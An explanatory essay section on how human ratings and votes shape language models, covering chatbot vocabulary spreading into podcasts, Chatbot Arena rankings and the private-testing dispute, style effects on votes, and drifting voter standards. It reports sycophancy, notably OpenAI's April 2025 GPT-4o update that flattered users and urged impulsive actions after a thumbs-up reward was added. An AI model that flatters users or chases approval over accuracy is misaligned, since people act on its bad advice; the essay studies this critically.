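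Juzek and Ward suggest that raters may like these words because people skimming unfamiliar text take them as a sign of quality. Age is another possible explanation, since raters tend to be young and nearly all the words were already becoming more common. Follow-up work has not supported some commentators' proposal that the words are more common in the raters' own varieties of English. If skimming is the explanation, the words influence raters much as the confident tone did in the wrong answer about putty, and have as little to do with whether an answer is correct.

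### Words that people pick up from chatbots

People also pick up words from models. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for this in podcasts, because a speaker cannot paste a chatbot's wording into a live conversation. For the revised version, they filtered out scripted speech, which left transcripts of 824,634 episodes up to April 2026.

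To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted average of other words that ChatGPT does not particularly favour and whose use had followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above this control 13 to 18 months after the release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. The rise was a little over 30% in podcasts about education and business, and there was none in sport. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. When the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier, false release dates, the rise disappeared.

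This is much stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of word counts before and after 2022. It does not show how the words reached a speaker, who might have talked to ChatGPT, read an article written with its help, or heard them from another guest. Academic talks are harder to interpret because a speaker may be repeating the wording of a written paper. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that words such as "significant" were becoming more common in both abstracts and presentations at machine learning conferences.

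To test direct influence, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. They secretly instructed the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup", and chose the word at random for each player. Afterwards the players did three minutes of unrelated puzzles and then described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

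Because assignment was random, the chatbot's choice of words must have caused the difference. But people pick up each other's words to a similar extent in ordinary conversation. The podcasts show a change that lasted for months, but not how it happened. Picking up words from a chatbot, as players did in the game, is one possible explanation, but the experiment covered a single session, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

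Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024. In the last six months of the data, it was 15% below the control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample of all subjects. By then people recognized the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than before.

Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer be treated as an independent anchor for the text that models train on. This seems right for style. A rater who learned from chatbots what good writing sounds like, and rewards answers that sound that way, reinforces habits that came from the models. It is not necessarily right for facts, since a plumber who picked up "meticulous" from ChatGPT still remembers which joints leaked. People may also be adopting models' beliefs about plumbing, but the podcast and game studies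 did not measure beliefs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, is unusually frank about how the update came to be released.

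OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

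A small increase in the weight given to thumbs ratings can be enough to turn training towards flattery, even if both signals score every reply as before. Suppose a homeowner writes that he is proud of having fixed a hot-water pipe with putty. In this invented example, a reply that warns him gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from the thumbs ratings, because some people resent being corrected. A reply that congratulates him gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings have 20% of the weight, the warning scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they have 40%, the congratulations score higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

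OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update.

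The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this problem because they relied on the same sort of judgement as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to replies that flatter them, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them, and a test that counts the ratings will record an improvement. The expert testers applied a different standard, because they knew the company's rules for model behaviour well and those rules explicitly discourage sycophancy. But they too judged the conversations before anyone had acted on the advice, so they knew no more than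 the users about how it would turn out.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, and the company's account does not describe a test that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The explanation is plausible because controlled tests have also found that raters' approval can diverge from accuracy, but it is still OpenAI's own interpretation of its failure.

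In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users see the results of the advice for themselves, as the shopping experiment with simulated outcomes suggests, unless they have stopped using ChatGPT by then. The company also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

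### How votes become a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a question and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad, and sees the models' names only after voting. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described the first 240,000 votes and reported good agreement between visitors and expert raters. For *Search Arena*, which covers answers based on web searches, experts reviewed 100 votes and agreed with the users 68% of the time when ties were left out, compared with 50% for guessing. *Search Arena* treats a vote as a statement of preference and does not claim that the winning answer is correct.

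Averaging each model's wins would favour models that had faced weak opponents, so Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula instead. Reward models use the same formula to score individual answers, but Arena uses it to give each model a single score. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A model that leads by 100 points should win 64% of its decisive votes, and one that leads by 17 should win 52%.

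The formula assumes that the recorded matches are a fair sample, that a chain of matches connects every model with every other, and that if model A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A will tend to beat C. Leads near the top of the table can be tiny. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the order of the leading models.

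### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of giving a few large companies an unfair advantage. They drew on about two million votes and 243 models. They disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

The researchers' main complaint was about private testing. A company could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see how each scored, and publish only the version it preferred. They counted 27 such versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

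When the best of several versions is chosen, part of its winning score is luck, as when a reward model picks the best of several answers. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but give two different figures for it, about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from twenty. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. It estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

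The disagreement is largely about the size and cause of that spread. The best of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. Luck alone would not produce a spread that large, because a score based on 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 6 points. With that error, the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure.

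Larger gains are possible if the versions really differ, but then the company has found a version that visitors like better, and LMArena thinks it is good that its site helps companies do that. Singh and colleagues worry that a rival with only one entry has no such chance, and that a version chosen this way may be good at winning votes on Arena without being better elsewhere. They call the policy undisclosed. LMArena says that it published its rules in March 2024 and that any company may enter as many versions as the site has room for.

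Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the scores are no evidence of a real difference. But a table that ranks models by score can still place identical models several ranks apart because of a chance gap of 17 points.

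The two sides also disagreed about how much data open models received. Companies can see the questions that visitors put to their models, which helps them learn what visitors want. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. LMArena answered that open models had 40.9%. The paper lists open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, separately at 29.7%. Including them brings its total for open models to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

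To find out whether such data help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of text. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. ArenaHard takes its questions from Arena, but as LMArena points out, a language model judges the answers. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to score better with an automated judge on Arena's questions. No people judged the answers, though they might well have agreed with the automated judge, since the paper cites a correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard's rankings and Arena's.

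LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said it would label a released model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Waiting for new votes deals fairly well with scores inflated by luck. LMArena's plans did not include publishing the scores of withheld versions, which Singh and colleagues had asked for.

### Votes for style

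In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena that it had customised for human preference, an early example of tuning a model for votes. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). In the voting data that LMArena then released, this version's answers were longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the publicly released version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro when Arena tested it. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the drop is only a rough measure of what the tuning achieved.

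Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined style on Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. They added measurable features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A wins) = σ(strength of model A − strength of model B + Σ γ_f × difference in feature f)

Here σ converts the total into a probability, and γ_f measures how strongly a feature, such as length, is associated with winning. They fitted this to about 127,000 votes. An answer had 11.0% higher odds of winning if it had one standard deviation more bold text than its rival, and 16.8% higher odds if its vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

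These are associations, and bold text may go with other qualities that people value. Formatting may also make an answer better, as when instructions for draining a pipe come as a list. Comparisons with outside tests did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability better, so Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

### Voters who become harder to please

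The mathematical results on retraining mostly assume that the judge's standards stay fixed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this assumption on 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models that had not changed during that time. For the same pair, the share of votes in which people judged both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

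The ranking was much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change, although more and more voters rejected both answers. Rejections also rose among returning voters, so a change of audience cannot explain all of the increase. Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, difficulty and type of question. However, they identified returning voters by network address and did not have the text of the questions or answers, so some less obvious change in the questions could still have contributed.

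Using better models may have made voters pickier by raising their expectations or by helping them notice errors they used to miss. Noticing more errors would make their verdicts more accurate, whereas higher expectations alone would add no new information about the world. Chen and colleagues count both as a rising standard, and their data cannot separate the two.

This drift matters more when training on single verdicts than on comparisons. An answer that got a thumbs-down in 2024 might have passed in 2023, so a developer who pools both years will mix two standards. Chen and colleagues show that most of the drift disappears after subtracting the drift measured on other unchanged models in the same months. The subtraction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. It makes the verdicts comparable over time but no more accurate.

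### What people vote for on ordinary websites

People who upvote answers on question-and-answer sites are not there to rate AI. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Because popular questions attract more votes, they compared each answer only with others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels of engagement. They asked language models to write an answer for each level. The differences between a model's low-engagement and high-engagement answers show what it associates with popularity. The researchers call this association AI preference.

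A language model scored every answer for logic, emotional appeal and memorable expression, and its scores correlated closely with those of human readers on a sample of 100 questions. When aiming for more engagement, the models writing answers added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. On the real sites, popular answers stood out more for emotion and expression, and explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with votes. A predictor trained on the models' answers ranked other AI answers accurately, with a correlation of 0.947, but its correlation with the real votes was −0.073.

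The models also did badly as judges. Given four real answers to a question, one from each level, they picked the most popular between 8% and 16% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A developer who used such a judge in place of these readers would be training towards the answers the judge picks, which are usually not the most popular ones.

Yet when 100 annotators compared AI answers with real ones side by side, they preferred the ordinary AI answers in 60.4% of comparisons, although they thought the AI answer looked more human in only 6.7%. After Zhang and colleagues revised the AI answers to remove excessive explanation, annotators preferred them in 67.4% of comparisons, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure that the revision helped.

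The upvotes and the side-by-side choices favoured different qualities, even though both came from people. Upvotes depend on who sees an answer and when, and people may upvote a joke. An annotator reads both answers and chooses one, but did not ask the question and does not need to use the reply. Zhang and colleagues treat votes as signs of engagement, not as direct measurements of what people want. A developer would need other evidence to know whether the popular answer about a leaking pipe was correct.
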